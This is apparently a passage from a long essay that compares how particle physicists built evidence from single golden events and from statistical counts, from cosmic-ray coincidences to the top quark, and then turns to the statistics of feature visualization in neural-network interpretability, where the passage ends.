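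The number of accidental pairs is easy to calculate, however. Call the longest gap that still counts as a coincidence the resolving time, *τ*. Each pulse in the upper counter then opens a window of length 2*τ*, from *τ* before the pulse to *τ* after it. If the lower counter fires at random *R*₂ times per second, the chance that one of its pulses falls in the window is 2*τR*₂, as long as this is small. The upper counter opens *R*₁ windows per second, so

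accidental coincidences per second = 2*τR*₁*R*₂.

The upper counter fired 19,814 times in 360 minutes and the lower one 10,562 times, or 0.917 and 0.489 pulses per second, with the gold in place in the attic of the laboratory. The expected accidental rate is 2 × 0.01 × 0.917 × 0.489 ≈ 0.009 per second, or about 194 pairs over the run. Bothe and Kolhörster had 743 coincidences left after subtracting the accidentals, which implies that the film held about 937 pairs. Random counts like these typically vary by about the square root of their average, here 14, so chance could easily have produced 180 or 210 pairs but not 937. Roughly one in five of the recorded pairs was still accidental, and there was no way to tell which ones.

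Bothe and Kolhörster also used the film to check the formula. Marks 0.01 to 0.02 cm apart were too far apart to count as a coincidence, but the formula predicts as many accidental pairs in that range as below 0.01 cm. They found the predicted number. This was a null test, which applies a method where the effect sought should be absent to see how often it appears anyway. It also showed that late responses from one counter were not causing them to miss real coincidences.

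To measure the gold's effect, they alternated 15-minute periods with and without it, so that slow drift in the counters would affect both. On the ground floor, beneath several concrete ceilings, the gold made no measurable difference. In the attic it reduced the coincidences from 986 to 743 over equal times, a drop of 243 ± 42. That uncertainty is slightly too small because it leaves out the random variation in the accidental coincidences they had subtracted. Including this variation raises the uncertainty to about 46, and the drop is still more than five times that.

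Gold thus reduced the number of charged particles about as gradually as lead was known to weaken cosmic radiation as a whole, and Bothe and Kolhörster concluded that the radiation consists of charged particles. They had also tried the method on gamma rays from radium, where they knew what to expect, and about 1 mm of aluminium was enough to stop the coincidences those rays caused. But they admitted that their step from radium to cosmic rays relied on theory about electrons far faster than any that physicists had studied. Their count also could not identify the penetrating particles. According to Galison, identifying them took further coincidence and anticoincidence experiments in the late 1930s, in which J. C. Street and E. C. Stevenson showed statistically that some particles with an electron's charge, the muons, go much deeper into lead than electrons do.

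The Italian physicist Bruno Rossi soon replaced the film with a vacuum-tube circuit that could register simultaneous pulses from any number of counters, according to the history *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi*. Adding a third counter greatly reduces accidental coincidences. If it fired as often as the lower counter in the attic, three unrelated particles would trigger all three counters together only once or twice in six hours, compared with 194 accidental coincidences for two counters.

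### Sixty antiprotons

Dirac's theory suggested that the proton, like the electron, should have a counterpart of opposite charge, and the builders of the Bevatron, an accelerator at Berkeley in California, planned it partly to produce this antiproton. *Observation of Antiprotons* (Chamberlain, Segrè and colleagues, 1955) reported the first clear evidence of it. Accidental pairs were only part of the problem in detecting antiprotons, because when the accelerator's protons struck a copper target, nearly all the negative particles that came off were pions. At the highest energy, one antiproton reached the detector for every 44,000 pions. Some pions decayed on the way, so the ratio at the target was one to 62,000.

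The group picked out antiprotons by mass, which it worked out from momentum and speed. Magnets bent the beam so that only particles with a momentum of about 1,190 MeV (in units where the speed of light is 1) reached the detectors. Two counters 40 feet apart then timed each particle. A pion with this momentum moves at 99% of the speed of light and takes about 40 billionths of a second. A particle as heavy as a proton moves at 78% and takes about 51. The mass follows from

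mass = momentum × √(1/*β*² − 1),

where *β* is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light. With *β* = 0.78, this gives 1,190 × 0.80 ≈ 955 MeV, close to the proton's 938.

Timing alone could not rule out pions. If one pion crossed the first counter and another crossed the second 51 billionths of a second later, the circuit would register a single slow particle. The group therefore added a Cherenkov counter, which detects the light that a fast particle gives off in a transparent material. It was designed to respond only to particles between 75% and 78% of the speed of light, but about 3% of pions scattered inside it and set it off anyway, which would have meant some 1,300 false signals for every antiproton. Another Cherenkov counter fired for anything faster than 79%, and the group rejected any event in which it did, so a pion now had to pass several independent tests at once to be counted.

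The group also photographed the pulses from each event on an oscilloscope screen. Each photograph showed when the counters had fired but little about what the particle looked like or did, so the photographs were valuable for the pattern they formed together. The circuit accepted flight times up to 6 billionths of a second before or after the expected time. The times for accidental pairs were spread across this range without bunching, while the antiproton times fell within one or two billionths of a second of each other.

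Chamberlain and colleagues relied most on another test. They kept the speed selection fixed and adjusted the magnets to let through particles with more or less momentum, so that the apparatus selected a different mass. If the signal had come from misidentified pions, it should have appeared at any setting. Instead, it peaked at the proton's mass and vanished on either side. The peak had the same shape as the one for ordinary protons.

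By then they had counted sixty antiprotons, but they conceded that an unknown negative particle with almost exactly the proton's mass could have produced the same counts. The following month, *Antiprotons* (Chamberlain, Segrè and Wiegand, 1955) listed four defining properties of an antiproton: the charge of an electron, the mass of a proton, stability, and the ability to annihilate with a proton or neutron. The counters had established the charge and mass but had not shown an annihilation.

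Photographic emulsion could show an annihilation, because an antiproton that stops in it leaves a star of tracks where it is annihilated. Physicists in Berkeley and Rome were already searching emulsions exposed at the Bevatron, but had found nothing when the counter group published. Galison writes that clear pictures followed soon afterwards, though the discovery claim had first rested on the counts. The encyclopedia entry *Antiproton, Discovery of* adds that physicists made emulsion images in conjunction with the electronic apparatus. The pictures showed annihilation, which the counts had not, but the counters had detected the antiproton first because they rejected pions automatically.

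### Forty-five decays

Another count, from 1963, overturned CP symmetry, a principle that most physicists expected to hold. Under CP symmetry, the laws of physics stay the same if every particle changes places with its antiparticle (C, for charge) and the world becomes its mirror image (P, for parity). The neutral K meson comes in a short-lived and a long-lived form. If CP symmetry were exact, the long-lived form could not decay into just two pions.

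In *The Experimental Discovery of CP Violation*, Cronin (2008) recalls that he and his Princeton University colleagues James Christenson, Val Fitch and René Turlay wanted to check a puzzling result about K mesons passing through hydrogen. They were not trying to break the rule. In their two-page proposal, they also promised "a new and much better limit" on the forbidden decay, which earlier experiments had shown to make up at most 0.3% of all decays. They ran this part of the experiment at Brookhaven for about 100 hours over five days in June 1963. During that time, the film ran out unnoticed, and the helium bag in which the mesons decayed sagged into the beam.

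Spark chambers on either side of the beam recorded two charged particles from each decay. The group assumed that both were pions, then calculated the mass of the particle they came from and the direction of their combined momentum. For a two-pion decay, the mass should be the K meson's 498 MeV and the direction should be along the beam. An ordinary decay also produces a third, neutral particle that carries off momentum undetected, so the combined momentum of the other two is usually at an angle to the beam. Occasionally it is along the beam, and the decay looks like the forbidden two-pion decay.

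Turlay's first analysis of the 5,211 reconstructed events showed about 50 more than expected along the beam. The group then remeasured the events nearest the beam direction on a more precise machine. *Fitch and Cronin share Nobel prize for CP violation* (Physics Today, 1980) reports 56 events in the final plot's peak, compared with 11 expected from ordinary decays. The 1964 report in Physics Today gives the excess as 45 ± 9 out of 22,700 decays, or about one in 500. The total of about 22,700 comes from dividing 5,211 by 0.23, because the apparatus detected ordinary decays only 23% as efficiently as two-pion decays.

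All 56 events had been photographed, but any of the photographs might have shown an ordinary decay whose third particle happened to leave the other two aligned, and about eleven probably did. A physicist looking for a golden event among them would have had no way to choose one.

Fitch recalled that the group spent six months "trying to kill the effect". One possible cause was that long-lived K mesons can turn into short-lived ones in matter, and short-lived ones are allowed to decay into two pions. But the helium was far too thin to cause an excess this large. The group also used this process to produce real two-pion decays all along the region, by putting a block of tungsten in the beam at five positions. These decays had the same mass, angles and positions as the 45 events.

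In August 1964 a group from the University of Illinois published data it had taken earlier in the same beam. About ten events fitted the forbidden decay, and the group suggested only that CP symmetry might fail. The Princeton group could claim a discovery because it had more events and had designed its apparatus to separate them from the background.

Even so, the count showed only that there were too many pairs of apparent pions. Physics Today's 1964 report mentions several ways to save CP symmetry, including an unseen new particle and a new kind of pion. Fitch and other colleagues ruled out the new kind of pion in 1965. They mixed decays of short-lived K mesons with the decays that CP symmetry forbids and found that the two reinforced each other like waves in step, which could not happen if they produced different kinds of pions.

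### Why five standard deviations

Physicists express the strength of an excess in standard deviations, written *σ* (sigma), which measure how much a result typically varies by chance. If background alone should produce *B* events on average, the count will usually fall within about √*B* of that number. An experiment that finds *N* events therefore has a significance of roughly

(*N* − *B*) / √*B*.

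Dividing the excess by √*B* assumes that *B* is known exactly and is not too small. In the CP experiment, the excess of 45 events is five times its published uncertainty of 9. Dividing 45 by √11, or about 3.3, would give nearly 14, but that treats the 11 expected events as exact and uses a formula that works poorly for such small numbers.

The table gives the chance that background alone produces an excess at least as large as the one observed. The last column multiplies that chance by 40,000 to give the number of such excesses a physicist would expect from background alone in 1,000 graphs with 40 intervals each.

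| Significance | Chance in one place | Expected false peaks in 40,000 places |
|---|---|---|
| 2*σ* | 1 in 44 | 910 |
| 3*σ* | 1 in 741 | 54 |
| 4*σ* | 1 in 31,600 | 1.3 |
| 5*σ* | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.01 |

Particle physicists look in so many places that they should expect chance to produce excesses of three standard deviations regularly. This is one reason they came to ask for five, which had become the usual standard for a discovery by the time of the top-quark searches of the 1990s. The other reason is that the calculation covers only chance. A strict threshold leaves some room for mistakes in the apparatus or the analysis, although it doesn't measure how large they are.

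Background alone has one chance in 3.5 million of producing an excess with a significance of five or more. The probability that the claim is wrong is a different number, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand and on whether the physicists calculated the background correctly.

### A wrong expected number

Suppose an experiment finds 1,100 events where physicists expected 1,000 from background. The excess is 100 events, and dividing it by the square root of 1,000, about 31.6, gives a significance of about 3.2*σ*. If the true background was 10% higher than they estimated, they should have expected 1,100 events, and there is no excess. If it was 5% higher, the significance falls to about 1.5*σ*.

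More data would not help. With a hundred times as many events, they would find 110,000 where they expected 100,000, and the significance would rise to nearly 32*σ*. The same 10% error would still account for every extra event. If the expected number has a fractional uncertainty *f*, a more honest formula is

(*N* − *B*) / √(*B* + (*fB*)²).

For 1,100 events over an expected background of 1,000, with *f* = 0.1, this gives 0.95*σ*. Collecting more data can never raise the significance above 1*σ*, because the excess and the uncertainty in the background both stay at 10% of the background as it grows.

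Measuring the background is therefore often more useful than collecting more events. Bothe and Kolhörster measured it by counting marks slightly too far apart to be coincidences. The antiproton group tuned its apparatus to a mass other than the antiproton's, so neither experiment relied entirely on an assumed number of background events.

### The pentaquark

Protons and neutrons each consist of three quarks, and mesons of a quark and an antiquark. In 2003 the LEPS group, at the SPring-8 laboratory in Japan, reported a particle that seemed to consist of four quarks and one antiquark. The evidence was a narrow peak in a graph of the masses of particles that might have decayed into a K meson and a neutron. Theorists had predicted such a particle, and several other groups, including the CLAS group at Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia, soon reported peaks at similar masses.

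The CLAS group then repeated its measurement with much more data, and the peak did not return. An invented example shows why such a failure is so damaging. Suppose the first run found 60 events in the peak where the physicists expected 36, a significance of 4*σ*. If the particle is real, 25 times as much data should contain about 1,500 events where they expect 900, which is 20*σ*. A real effect grows in proportion to the amount of data, while chance variation grows only as the square root of that amount, so a chance peak will shrink relative to the expected count and disappear.

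A small error in the estimated background could also have made the first peak look far too convincing. If the expected number was 45 rather than 36, the 60 events were an excess of only 2.2*σ*. When a graph has few events, the physicist has to guess the background's shape under the peak from the scattered points around it. A larger sample shows that shape much more clearly.

Agreement among several groups was weaker evidence than it seemed, because each knew where to look from the theory and from the other groups. The later failure concerned only this particle. The pentaquarks that the LHCb group at CERN reported in 2015 are different particles, which contain heavier quarks.

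### Cuts chosen after seeing the data

Every experiment in this section depended on cuts, and physicists can inflate the significance of a peak by adjusting the cuts once they know how this changes the result. Suppose again that a physicist expects 36 background events in some region, but this time finds 50 events, for a significance of 2.3*σ*. She notices a cluster of eight more just outside two of her limits and moves the limits to include it. In the slightly larger region, she expects 38 background events and finds 58 events. The significance rises to 3.2*σ*, although she has learned nothing new about the particle.

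She may not intend to cheat. She may believe the wider limits are more sensible, and they might be, but she probably would not have moved them to include an empty strip. The usual calculation assumes she would have used the same limits whatever the data looked like.

Trying many cuts has a similar effect. If a physicist tries 20 independent selections on pure background, the chance that at least one reaches 3*σ* is 1 − (1 − 1/741)²⁰, or about 2.7%. The result she reports as a 1-in-741 accident therefore has a chance of about 1 in 37, equivalent to about 1.9*σ*. In practice the selections share many events, so the inflation is smaller. It is also hard to calculate, because few people record every cut they tried or would have tried if the first had disappointed them.

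The cuts that image physicists disliked most, those built into the electronics, are safer in this respect because nobody can loosen them afterwards. Cuts in later analysis are easier to adjust, so physicists now often use a blind analysis, settling the selection before they look at the result. They can develop the selection on simulated events, or on data outside the region where the new particle should appear.

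If the cuts were not fixed in advance, researchers can check whether the effect survives reasonable changes to them. Cronin's account allows a rough check. One early plot of the forbidden decays used masses from 490 to 510 MeV and showed an excess of about 50 events. A page in his notebook used a wider range, from 480 to 510 MeV, and finer intervals of angle, and gave 42. The more precise measurements gave 45. An excess that depended on one lucky choice of limits would probably have changed more. But neither this check nor a blind analysis corrects a bad estimate of the background. A physicist who fixes every cut in advance but expects 1,000 events instead of the correct 1,100 will still report an excess of 3.2*σ*.

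## Discoveries that used both, and the objection that all of it is statistics

In 1973 two rival teams had three kinds of evidence for a new effect, the weak neutral current: a single remarkable bubble-chamber picture, a count of many less remarkable pictures from the same chamber, and a count from a detector in the logic tradition. The effect involves neutrinos, which have no charge, leave no track and rarely interact with matter. When a neutrino of the kind used in these experiments hits a nucleus, it usually turns into a muon. Physicists call this a charged current because the neutrino and the nucleus exchange electric charge. In a neutral-current collision the neutrino stays a neutrino and leaves undetected, so a detector can record only the recoil of whatever the neutrino struck.

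Few physicists expected to find such collisions. *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* (Galison, 1983) cites a 1969 textbook with a section on the "Absence of Neutral Lepton Currents". Both teams had designed their experiments for other purposes, including a search for the W, a charged particle that many theorists expected to carry the weak force. A theory by Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam also required a neutral carrier, the Z, and therefore neutral currents. But theorists gave the theory little attention until 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft proved that they could calculate with it to higher and higher accuracy without adding new constants each time.

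### A lone electron and showers without muons

Gargamelle was a large bubble chamber at CERN, filled with a heavy liquid. One of its photographs shows an electron track that begins in the middle of the liquid and runs along the direction of the beam, with nothing else visible at its starting point. A neutrino or antineutrino that bounced off an electron in the liquid would produce exactly this picture. The most worrying alternative was that one of the few electron-type neutrinos in the beam had hit a neutron, producing an electron and a proton too slow to leave a visible track. The team argued that the expected number of such events in all the film was far less than one.

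The other pictures showed a shower of hadrons (particles made of quarks, such as protons and pions) and no muon. Galison reports that the physicists had at first classified pictures like these as "neutron stars", meaning collisions in which a neutron from outside had struck a nucleus in the chamber. Neutrons and neutrinos both arrive without leaving a track, and both can cause the same shower, so the team could not tell from a single picture which particle was responsible. They had to estimate how many showers neutrons could account for. One clue was where the showers occurred, because the dense liquid stops neutrons quickly. Neutrons should therefore cause showers mostly near the walls, while neutrinos should cause them throughout the chamber.

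The team published both results on 3 September 1973. Its paper on the lone electron was titled *Search for Elastic Muon Neutrino-Electron Scattering*, and the title of its paper on the showers began *Observation of Neutrino-Like Interactions*. In the titles, at least, the team made the stronger claim for the count, although the electron picture looks much more like a golden event.

The rival experiment, E1A, ran at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory (Fermilab), near Chicago. Its spark chambers also recorded showers without muons, but its physicists suspected that some muons had left at a wide angle and missed the detectors. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 of 1,000 collisions produce no muon. If the muons from 80 of the other 800 collisions escaped detection, the team would count 280 muonless collisions. Moving the muon detectors closer would catch the wide-angle muons,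 but some hadrons might then get through the shielding and set off the detectors. If that happened in 150 of the 200 muonless collisions, the team would count only 50.

E1A ran into both problems. It submitted its paper in August 1973 and revised it in September, but the paper did not appear until the following April. In the meantime the team rearranged its apparatus to catch more muons, and most of its muonless events disappeared. The physicists came close to announcing that neutral currents did not exist. Then they worked out how many hadrons they had been counting as muons, and the surplus of muonless events returned.

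No single piece of evidence persuaded everyone. The electron picture gave some Gargamelle physicists confidence early on and encouraged the team to take its muonless showers seriously, but others first wanted a convincing estimate of the neutron background. The E1A physicists had no such picture and were convinced only after repeatedly trying and failing to explain their surplus away. Physicists elsewhere had good reason to wait, because the two experiments seemed to contradict each other for part of the autumn.

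The sociologist Andrew Pickering has argued that physicists constructed neutral currents, rather than discovering them, to further the interests of their field. In the symposium on Galison's book, the philosopher William McKinney cites this as an example of science explained by social interests. The new theory certainly affected which pictures physicists thought worth re-examining. But its influence explains less well why E1A's surplus vanished and returned, since that depended on how many hadrons could get through the shielding.

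### One picture as a very small count

Even the lone electron depended on an estimate of how many such pictures other causes should have produced. In *Golden Events and Statistics* (1999), the philosopher Kent Staley turned this into a general objection to Galison's distinction. Staley argues that a golden event persuades physicists because background alone would be very unlikely to produce it, and that counter physicists make the same statistical judgement about a surplus of coincidences. If Staley is right, the image tradition never had a separate form of proof.

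The arithmetic is easy to check. If background should produce *b* events on average, and they occur independently, the chance of getting exactly *k* of them is

*b*ᵏ × e⁻ᵇ / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. Suppose that a team expects 0.03 background events in all its film. The chance of none is e^(−0.03), or 97.0%, so the chance of one or more is 3.0%. The chance of exactly one is 2.9%, which leaves only 0.04% for two or more.

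| Pictures found, with 0.03 expected | Chance from background alone | Equivalent significance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 3.0% | 1.9*σ* |
| At least two | 0.04% | 3.3*σ* |
| At least three | 0.0004% | 4.4*σ* |

A single picture of this kind falls short of two standard deviations, well below the usual five. To reach five, it would need an expected background below about 0.0000003 events, and nobody could estimate a background that small with much confidence. Even an expected background of 0.03 events is hard to establish. If the true figure were 0.09, the chance of at least one background picture would rise to 8.6%. A second picture would make the background explanation almost 70 times less likely.

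Two physicists can also reasonably draw different conclusions from the same picture. Suppose that the new effect, if real, should add one picture on average. Seeing exactly one picture is then about 13 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not. A physicist who started at even odds should now be about 93% sure that the effect is real, while one who started at odds of 1 to 100 should be only about 11% sure. In 1973 a physicist who took Weinberg and Salam seriously would have started nearer even odds, and one who trusted the textbooks nearer 1 to 100.

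Staley (2004), in *The Evidence for the Top Quark*, adopts the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of evidence rather than treating evidence as a change in degrees of belief. On Mayo's account, a result is evidence for a hypothesis if it fits the hypothesis and would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. Mayo calls the second condition severity. The account does not distinguish between photographs and counts, and both Anderson's photograph of the positron and the 45 surplus decays that overturned CP symmetry meet the severity condition.

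### Where the small number comes from

It is easy to get the impression from the table that the detail in a picture is irrelevant, since every picture adds one to the count. The detail matters because it lowers the expected background. Suppose that *n* ordinary events could imitate the effect, and that each must pass several independent checks before a physicist will mistake it for the real thing. If fractions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on pass each check, then

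expected background = *n* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

With 100,000 ordinary events and five checks that each let through one ordinary event in 20, the expected background is 100,000 / 20⁵, or about 0.03 events. A physicist who makes only the first check will have about 5,000 background events. The standard deviation of that count is about 71, so she needs a surplus of about 350 events to reach five standard deviations. She can't detect an effect that produces one event in the whole experiment, but she can detect one that produces 400 without making the other four checks.

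Image physicists mostly reduced the background by making more checks on each event, while counter physicists overcame it by collecting more events. Both methods are statistical in Staley's sense, but they go wrong in different ways. A surplus is misleading if the background estimate is slightly wrong, as with the 10% error in the previous section, whereas a detailed event is misleading if the checks on it are less independent than they look. In the example, if every ordinary event that passes the fourth check also passes the fifth, the expected background is 0.6 rather than 0.03, so a single picture would not be surprising. The omega-minus photograph has some of this weakness, because the team calculated the masses at the top of the decay chain from measurements it had already used lower down.

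Staley's argument is less convincing where nobody can estimate the background. Cabrera had no such estimate for his monopole detector, so he had to judge the Valentine's Day jump from what he knew about superconductors and about the effect of rapping the detector with a screwdriver handle. This could be called an informal judgement of probability, but if every judgement that something would be surprising counts as statistics, the claim that golden events are statistical is almost trivial.

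Physicists have often reasoned statistically without calculating a probability. Staley (2013), in *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics*, notes that the physicists who announced the eta meson in 1961 reported only the number of events they found, the number they expected from background, and a histogram with a clear peak. The peak came from bubble-chamber film, so an instrument from the image tradition had provided the data for a statistical argument typical of the counter tradition.

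### What physicists did and what justified it

Galison does not appear to have published a reply to Staley, but his answers to other critics show what his distinction was for. In *Author's Response* (Galison, 1999), he tells Hughes that his argument about the reality of particles is historical. He wants to know how physicists came to treat cloud-chamber tracks as the best evidence that subatomic particles exist. Max Born, for example, thought a cloud chamber gave better evidence for a proton than an eyewitness could give that someone had shot a man, because the witness cannot see the bullet in flight. Galison says that he "brackets" the particles and studies how methods of demonstration became routine.

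A historian can be right about all this even if Born was wrong about why the tracks were convincing. Barboni's table and the careers of Reines and Powell are evidence that physicists formed two traditions, which differed in training, skills and the kinds of evidence people were willing to accept. Counting careers can't settle whether the traditions had two forms of proof, because that depends on what justifies a conclusion. The *Introduction* to a dissertation on the search for the top quark makes a similar distinction. It credits Galison's 1987 book *How Experiments End* with showing what constrains experimenters' beliefs, but finds no analysis there of when their data give them a reason to believe something.

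However, the two claims are not entirely separate, because Galison defines his traditions partly by their form of argument. The comparison with interpretability depends only on that part of the definition, so it needs a version that Staley's objection does not refute. The version above meets this requirement by distinguishing evidence that consists of many checks on one case from evidence that consists of one or a few checks on many cases.

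Galison says that the two traditions eventually merged in teaching, technique and argument. If both had always argued statistically, as Staley claims, physicists needed machines that could make many checks on many events, but they had no need to reconcile two kinds of proof.

### From film to the computer screen

Historians disagree about when the merger happened. Galison places it in the last quarter of the twentieth century, while David Gooding, another contributor to the symposium on Galison's book, thinks the traditions began to converge by the 1960s. Hughes goes back further, to the counter-controlled cloud chamber of 1932–33. C. T. R. Wilson, who had invented the cloud chamber, complained at the time that Blackett and Occhialini had the "luxuries" of a chamber, counters and a magnetic field together. Hughes also points to Donald Glaser's early attempts to connect bubble chambers to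 counters, which he says Galison plays down. He suspects that Galison exaggerated the early opposition between the traditions so that he could present the electronic detectors of the 1980s as resolving it.

Galison does not address the hybrid chamber in his reply to Hughes, but his later date is still defensible. In Blackett and Occhialini's apparatus, the counters triggered the photograph, and the photograph was the evidence. A physicist could use either part without the other. In the time projection chamber, which David Nygren developed at Berkeley in the 1970s, the same electronic signals provide both the picture and the count.

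A time projection chamber is a large volume of gas in an electric field. A charged particle frees electrons along its path, and the field pulls them towards one end, where wires and small metal pads detect them. The place where an electron arrives gives two coordinates of its starting point, and the arrival time gives the third, because the electrons drift at a known, steady speed. At 5 cm per microsecond, for example, an electron that arrives 10 microseconds after the collision has drifted 50 cm. A computer calculates the starting point for every group of electrons and joins the points into tracks. Gooding describes the result as combining the quality of images with the quantity of data.

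Unlike photographs, the pictures on the screen are drawn by a program, which groups the signals that seem to belong together and fits a smooth curve to them. The physicist can turn the event around or remove tracks that don't interest her, which nobody could do with film. But if the program joins signals from two different particles, it will draw a clean line that no particle followed. Physicists who doubted a bubble-chamber measurement could look at the bubbles on the film again, but the data behind an electronic picture are only lists of voltages and times, so they have to check the picture with another program.

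Simulations also became part of the argument. Physicists use Monte Carlo programs, which generate many random artificial collisions, to predict how often known processes will imitate a new one. Galison reports that the people who wrote these programs fitted in with neither the theorists nor the experimenters. Their work matters a great deal to Staley's objection because the expected background in a large modern detector often depends on a simulation. A picture that seems self-explanatory may therefore convince only someone who trusts the program.

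Early in 1983, physicists at CERN announced the discovery of the W, the charged particle that both neutrino experiments had once set out to find. Their evidence was a handful of electronically recorded events. Carlo Rubbia, who had worked on E1A, led UA1, the larger of the two teams. A W can decay into an electron and a neutrino. The detector cannot register the neutrino, but it can measure everything else. The measured momenta at right angles to the beam do not balance, and the missing momentum shows which way the neutrino went.

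UA1 searched for collisions with an energetic electron well away from other particles, and separately for collisions with a large amount of missing momentum. Both searches led to the same events. The team could display each event as a picture and inspect it, as bubble-chamber physicists had done. It also had more than one event, and theory had predicted the W's approximate mass. Even a handful of events can be strong evidence. If background were expected to produce half an event on average, it would produce five or more in only about one in 6,000 such experiments. The case for the W needed both strict checks on each event and several events, so it is hard to assign to either of Galison's traditions.

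### Twelve events and event 417

Physicists searching for the top quark, the heaviest of the six kinds of quark, could again choose between a count and a single event as evidence. Two large collaborations at Fermilab, CDF and D-zero, looked for it in collisions between protons and antiprotons. A top quark decays too quickly to leave a track in a detector, so they had to look for signs of its decay: electrons or muons, missing momentum from neutrinos, and jets, which are narrow sprays of hadrons.

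Europhysics News (1994) describes CDF's cleanest search, which required an energetic electron or muon from each of the two top quarks. Only about 5% of top pairs decay this way, and CDF found two events, each with one electron and one muon. Other searches looked for a single electron or muon with several jets, at least one of them from a bottom quark. These decays are more common, but processes that resemble them are also more common. According to Symmetry's *CDF top quark*, none of CDF's three search groups had a convincing signal in the spring of 1993, and some members proposed combining the results.

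Pobojewski reported in an article for the University of Michigan that CDF had selected 12 events from more than a trillion collisions. *What They Are and What They're Good For*, a chapter of the dissertation on the search, gives the result as 15 counts, with a 0.26% chance that background alone would produce as many. The numbers differ because some events passed more than one of CDF's tests for a top quark, and CDF had to decide whether to count events or passed tests. The collaboration argued over this and many other points, according to a review of Staley's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

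The choice matters. If background averages six, it will produce 12 or more in 2.0% of experiments but 15 or more in only 0.14%. These figures exaggerate the difference because background events can also pass two tests, which changes the expected number too. CDF's 0.26% corresponds to about 2.8 standard deviations, and a simple Poisson calculation gives the same chance if the expected background is a little over six counts.

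The more optimistic members of CDF wanted to publish the top-quark result as a "Discovery", and the sceptics as a "Search". In April 1994 they settled on "Evidence". Scientific American reported that William Carithers, a CDF spokesperson, told journalists, "Now, we're not claiming a discovery". Physics Today's *Fermilab Tevatron collider group goes over the top cautiously* (1994) said the discovery would probably be a long process rather than one dramatic event, because top quarks were rare, their decays complicated and the backgrounds large.

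By counting events, CDF gave up much of the detail that its detector recorded, because a spectacular event counted no more than one that barely passed the cuts. *What They Are and What They're Good For* illustrates the method with an imaginary search for black swans among ravens that look like swans but have slightly shorter necks. A researcher could measure every neck and compare the average with the one she would expect from ravens alone. CDF's method was more like counting the birds whose necks exceeded a certain length. Some members proposed likelihood methods, which consider how closely each event resembles a top decay, not only whether it passes the cuts, but many colleagues distrusted the assumptions these methods required. The CDF physicist Dan Amidei remarked that people would spend years building hardware to count things but were unwilling to learn a new mathematical formalism.

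In January 1993, according to Symmetry, D-zero recorded a collision unlike any it had seen before. Staley's book reproduces it as event 417, in a diagram that shows the energy in each direction as the height of a block. Science 2.0's *Top Secret*, a blog post about the rivalry between the collaborations, says that some D-zero members considered claiming discovery of the top quark on this event alone.

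Their colleagues agreed that a top quark could have produced it, but many warned that it might instead come from a completely new kind of interaction. This doubt differs from the one in the Poisson calculation. If known processes had only a 0.1% chance of producing event 417, the event would be strong evidence of something unfamiliar, but not of the top quark in particular. Physicists could identify the omega-minus from a photograph because it matched a mass that theory had given in advance to within about 1%. They had no such precise mass for the top quark, so they had less to compare a single event with.

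D-zero decided to wait for more data. When it published its early results, it had nine events and expected 3.8 from background. According to Science 2.0, this was an excess of 1.9 standard deviations, and background alone would produce one at least that large about 3% of the time. A Poisson calculation that treats 3.8 as exact gives 1.6%, so the published estimate is slightly more conservative. D-zero claimed only a lower limit on the quark's mass. It gave up the chance to be first, although a discovery claim based on event 417 would probably have been right.

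Both collaborations announced the discovery on 2 March 1995. Grannis's *Top at 25* gives CDF's main result as 50 identifications of jets from bottom quarks, where background should have produced 22.1 ± 2.9. Together with CDF's six events of the cleaner kind, these identifications excluded background as the sole cause at 4.8 standard deviations. The formula from the previous section, which includes the uncertainty in the background, gives about 5.1 standard deviations for the identifications alone, so they provided most of the strength of CDF's case.

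The claim rested on counts, but physicists could also examine individual candidate events in detail. Physics World's review of Staley's book says that the CDF collaboration designed its detector to extract as much precise information as possible from each event, rather than to look for the top quark or any other particular particle. This is close to what image physicists had wanted from a bubble chamber. The list of figures in Staley's book includes three views of one striking CDF collision. They show the energy in each direction, the signals in the muon detectors, and a close-up of a jet in which some tracks begin away from the point of collision. Such a displacement suggests a bottom quark, because a particle containing one travels a short distance before it decays.

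The discovery did not settle whether the 1994 evidence had been as strong as CDF said. Staley reports that some members used new data and newer methods to question it, because they believed bias in the earlier tests had exaggerated its significance. By then the larger sample had convinced both collaborations that the top quark existed.

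## Feature visualizations and single-prompt attribution graphs

Interpretability researchers also make pictures of individual cases, but they construct far more of the picture than a bubble-chamber physicist did. *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017) distinguishes two lines of work. Feature visualization generates examples to show what a network, or some part of it, responds to. Attribution tries to identify which parts of an existing example made the network respond as it did. The attribution graph is a recent and much more detailed form of attribution.

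### Making an image for one unit

The gradient lists, for every pixel of an image, how much a chosen unit's activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Feature visualization starts with random noise, calculates the gradient, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats these steps many times. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the network's weights, which stay fixed during feature visualization.

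If *x* is the image and *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation, each step replaces *x* with

*x* + *η* × gradient of [*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)],

where *η* is a small step size, *R*(*x*) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and *λ* sets how much the penalty matters. Without the penalty, the result often resembles coloured static. It activates the unit strongly, but nobody can tell what it depicts. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several penalties and similar restrictions that together produced much more recognizable pictures. Researchers may penalize sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the image slightly between steps, or keep shifting it by a few pixels, so that a pattern that works in only one exact position gains nothing.

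The penalty makes the picture legible, but it also changes what the picture shows. Suppose an image has just two neighbouring pixels, with brightness *x* and *y*, and a unit's activation is 3*x* + *y*. If the penalty is ½(*x*² + *y*²), which discourages extreme values, the program produces *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, with an activation of 10. Adding ½(*x* − *y*)² to discourage contrast changes the result to *x* = 7/3 and *y* = 5/3, with an activation of about 8.7. The same unit is therefore pictured as a bright pixel beside a dim one under the first penalty and as two similar greys under the second.

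Researchers choose such settings partly by repeatedly adjusting the objective and other parameters and judging the resulting pictures, according to an essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems. The essay adds that the field has no culture of pre-registration, the practice of specifying a procedure before using it. Adjusting the settings this way resembles a physicist moving the limits of a selection after seeing which events it lets in. A recognizable picture is weaker evidence if researchers kept adjusting the method until one appeared. However, such adjustment can't easily explain why the same settings produce a dog's snout for one unit and a wheel for another.

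### Several arguments for one curve

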